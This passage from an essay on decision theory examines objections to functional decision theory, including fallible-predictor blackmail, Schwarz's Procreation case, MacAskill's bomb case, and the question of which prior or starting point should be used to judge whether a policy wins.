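The same conflict arises in blackmail, which is closer to ordinary life. In Soares and Fallenstein's story, a researcher who predicts perfectly releases his virus only against programs that will pay. *Functional Decision Theory* adds a blackmailer who makes mistakes. She has written a program that will publish something damaging, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim sends her $1,000 within a day. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, but 0.09% of the time she wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay.

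If Fiona's policy is to pay, she always gets the letter and loses $1,000. If her policy is to refuse, she gets the letter 0.09% of the time and loses $1,000,000 when she does, which comes to $900 on average. So she refuses. She does this even with the letter in her hand, knowing that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that refusing will cost her a million dollars. If the error rate were 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, and she would pay. (The paper prints 0.011%, but at that rate refusing would cost only $110.)

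An FDT agent therefore refuses only when the blackmailer's error rate is lower than the demand divided by the harm. One commenter on Schwarz's post thought this answered Schwarz's main example, since an FDT agent will pay a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. Schwarz replied that, whatever the demand, the agent should still refuse if the blackmailer is reliable enough. If the harm is $100,000 and the demand is $1, the threshold is one error in 100,000. With a blackmailer who errs once in a million, an agent who refuses loses 10 cents on average, while one who pays loses $1.

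In Schwarz's example, you have done something that will ruin you if it becomes public, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1 once. She is extremely good at predicting people, though not infallible. You are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter anyone. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay, and he calls FDT's advice to refuse insane. He grants that people who refuse are blackmailed less often, but asks how that is relevant to someone who is already being blackmailed: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

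He admits that this "isn't much of an objection", because Yudkowsky and Soares have the opposite reaction and neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. His referee's report adds a more technical complaint. Under FDT, you judge refusing mainly by imagining a world in which the letter never came, so the expected utility of refusing comes mainly from a situation in which you don't refuse anything. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. They write that an agent should be ready to imagine that her observations were different, even if she gets low utility in the world she actually observes.

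Another commenter defended FDT by arguing that Schwarz's losing situation is impossible with a perfect predictor, since a refuser would never get the letter. With a fallible predictor, the commenter said, it is rarer than the situations in which refusers gain. Schwarz replied that he meant a fallible blackmailer, so the situation is possible. He agrees that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he doesn't think this shows which theory is right.

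Someone quoted a further defense, by the LessWrong user dxu, in Schwarz's comment section. The story doesn't specify whether the person reading the letter is the real you or the hypothetical you the blackmailer is thinking about. According to dxu, your decision settles this, because if you refuse, you are very probably the hypothetical one. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

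The strength of dxu's defense depends on how the blackmailer makes her predictions. If she runs a simulation so detailed that the simulated person has experiences like yours, you may be unable to tell whether you are the simulated person. But a causal theorist could then refuse too, because the simulated person's refusal would cause the blackmailer to hold back. If the blackmailer only reasons shrewdly about your character, there is no simulated person reading a letter, and dxu's argument is just a vivid restatement of the claim that you should follow the best policy.

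Schwarz also disputes what the success of refusers would show. A proud agent who would rather ruin both herself and the blackmailer than submit will refuse even if she follows CDT, and blackmailers who know this will leave her alone. Two prisoners who care about each other's sentences as much as their own will both stay silent, for purely causal reasons. Schwarz says that to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would give it CDT and make it care about what happens to others. So evolution or an engineer could produce agents who resist blackmail without changing their decision theory. A commenter objected that this confuses an agent's goals with its strategies and gives up any standard for comparing decision theories. Pride is also less precise than Fiona's rule, since a proud agent won't start paying when the blackmailer's error rate rises from 0.09% to 0.11%.

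Followers of FDT can also do worse with no obvious benefit in return. In Schwarz's example Procreation, you know that having children would make your life miserable. You also have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably have had none, and you wouldn't exist. You would rather exist miserably than not exist, so under FDT you should have children, while a causal theorist in your place has none and lives happily.

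One commenter objected that your father can't have faced quite the same choice, because his existence didn't depend on his decision the way yours does. Schwarz answered that the story requires only that you have reason to *believe* he did. Another thought the comparison unequal, because childlessness goes with never having been born for the FDT agent but with a good life for the causal agent. That objection is hard to assess because it depends on whether people who were never born count as losers.

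### A bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* has the most extreme case. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a bomb, and taking it will certainly burn you to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to find out which box you would take. If she predicted Right, she put the bomb in Left, and if she predicted Left, she put nothing in either box. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. You are the last person in the universe, and no one will ever predict your choices again.

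FDT recommends taking Left. Someone whose policy is to take Left regardless of the note finds a bomb there only if the predictor made a mistake. If she values her life at $1,000,000, the expected cost of that risk is a millionth of a trillionth of a dollar. Someone whose policy is to take Right pays $100 every time. Right is the better policy only for someone who values her life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

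MacAskill thinks this advice is clearly wrong, since you can see the bomb and can save your life for $100. He defends a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires you to choose the option with the highest payoff whenever you are certain what each option will bring. Taking Left violates this principle, because you would die to save $100. Your choice also can't influence anyone, because the predictor is dead and nobody else is left.

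Defenders of FDT can use the standard that Demski proposed in his reply to MacAskill, which judges a way of deciding by its results across all the cases the setup produces. Of a trillion trillion people who would take Left, about one burns and the rest save $100 each. Anyone who has crossed a busy street to save money has accepted a far larger risk of death for a far smaller reward. Defenders can also argue that Guaranteed Payoffs forbids paying the driver once you have reached town, so people who think it rational to pay him have already given up the principle. The bomb case differs only in how much the agent loses.

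Crossing a street is a poor analogy for the moment of choice, though. Someone who decides to cross doesn't yet see a car, and when she sees one, she steps back. The defender has to say that it can be rational to walk on in front of the car because people who would walk on so rarely meet one. This position is consistent and follows from judging winning in advance, but it requires more than a willingness to take small risks.

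The error rate also makes it hard to know how much weight to give our reaction to the case. No one can be so sure of her eyesight that the chance of a mistake is below one in a trillion trillion. A real person who was firmly disposed to take Left and seemed to see a bomb there should think it more likely that she was dreaming or had been tricked than that the predictor had made a mistake. MacAskill can stipulate that the bomb is real and that you know it. But then we have to imagine a degree of certainty that no one has ever had, and our horror at taking Left may come from more ordinary cases, where predictors often fail.

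Even people who accept the winning criterion can disagree about this case. If the predictor died before you were born, Greene wouldn't count her prediction as a test of your rationality. Under FDT, the time of her death makes no difference, because she ran the same procedure you are running now.

### Which average?

Each argument for the losing act depends on calculating expected winnings from a particular moment, such as before the prediction or before the toss. Choosing an earlier or later moment can change the advice. In counterfactual mugging, you should pay if you calculate from before the toss and refuse if you calculate from after it. It isn't obvious why the calculation should start just before the toss rather than earlier.

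Suppose you haven't met any predictors yet, and a rival predictor gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega. Let m be the chance that you will meet Omega and r the chance that you will meet the rival. Being a payer is worth $4,950 × m on average, and being a refuser is worth $10,000 × r, so paying is the winning policy only if m is more than about 2.02 times r. If Omega then appears and the rival doesn't, an agent who updates will think she has learned which of them matters. An updateless agent keeps using the original values of m and r, so whether she should pay the $100 depends on probabilities that she had, or should have had, before she knew anything about either predictor.

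Meacham's theory has the same difficulty, since his agent also plans from a point before she had any evidence. Greene notes that the plan chosen from that point might change if the prediction were made at a different time or the prizes were closer in size, even though people whose theory tells them to take one box would do just as well as before.

A variant of counterfactual mugging replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi. If the digit is odd, Omega asks you for $1,000. If it is even, Omega gives you $1,000,000, provided it predicts that you would have paid had the digit been odd. Before you work out the digit, the policy of paying seems to be worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500. You then find that the digit is odd. Unlike the coin, it could never have come out the other way, and a better mathematician would have known this from the start. To justify paying, you have to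 judge your policy from a state in which you don't know the digit but do know enough to understand the game, and nobody has given a rule for how much arithmetic to treat as unknown.

We also have to choose which problems to count. One commenter on Schwarz's post compared thought experiments to the small tests that programmers run on their code. One program represents the theory and outputs a strategy, another represents the problem and scores that strategy, and the test is whether the theory gets the top score. He claimed that FDT passes all such tests and that other theories don't. Schwarz replied that someone has to decide what counts as passing, and that by his own standard FDT fails every test in his post. For the blackmail problem, the programmer has to choose whether the scoring program starts before the blackmailer makes her prediction or when the letter arrives. Even Greene suspects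 that no theory does best in every problem that would be an appropriate test.

We can't use the winning criterion to choose the starting point as well, because we need probabilities to work out which prior wins on average. If we score agents using a given prior, an agent who plans with that prior gets the top score, so each prior comes out best by its own standard, much as alphabetical decision theory does. If we avoid probabilities and score agents by what actually happened, the winner at counterfactual mugging is the person who refused, because the coin did land tails. In Newcomb's problem, the winner is whoever took both boxes, given what the boxes turned out to hold. Someone who wants to one-box, pay Omega and refuse the blackmailer therefore has to choose a starting point between complete ignorance and complete knowledge, and needs a reason for that choice that doesn't depend on who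 wins. Greene's reason is that a test should begin when the agent could first have adopted her theory. Yudkowsky and Soares offer no formal answer. They write that they don't yet know whether FDT is the optimal theory, or even, on a formal level, "what optimality consists in".
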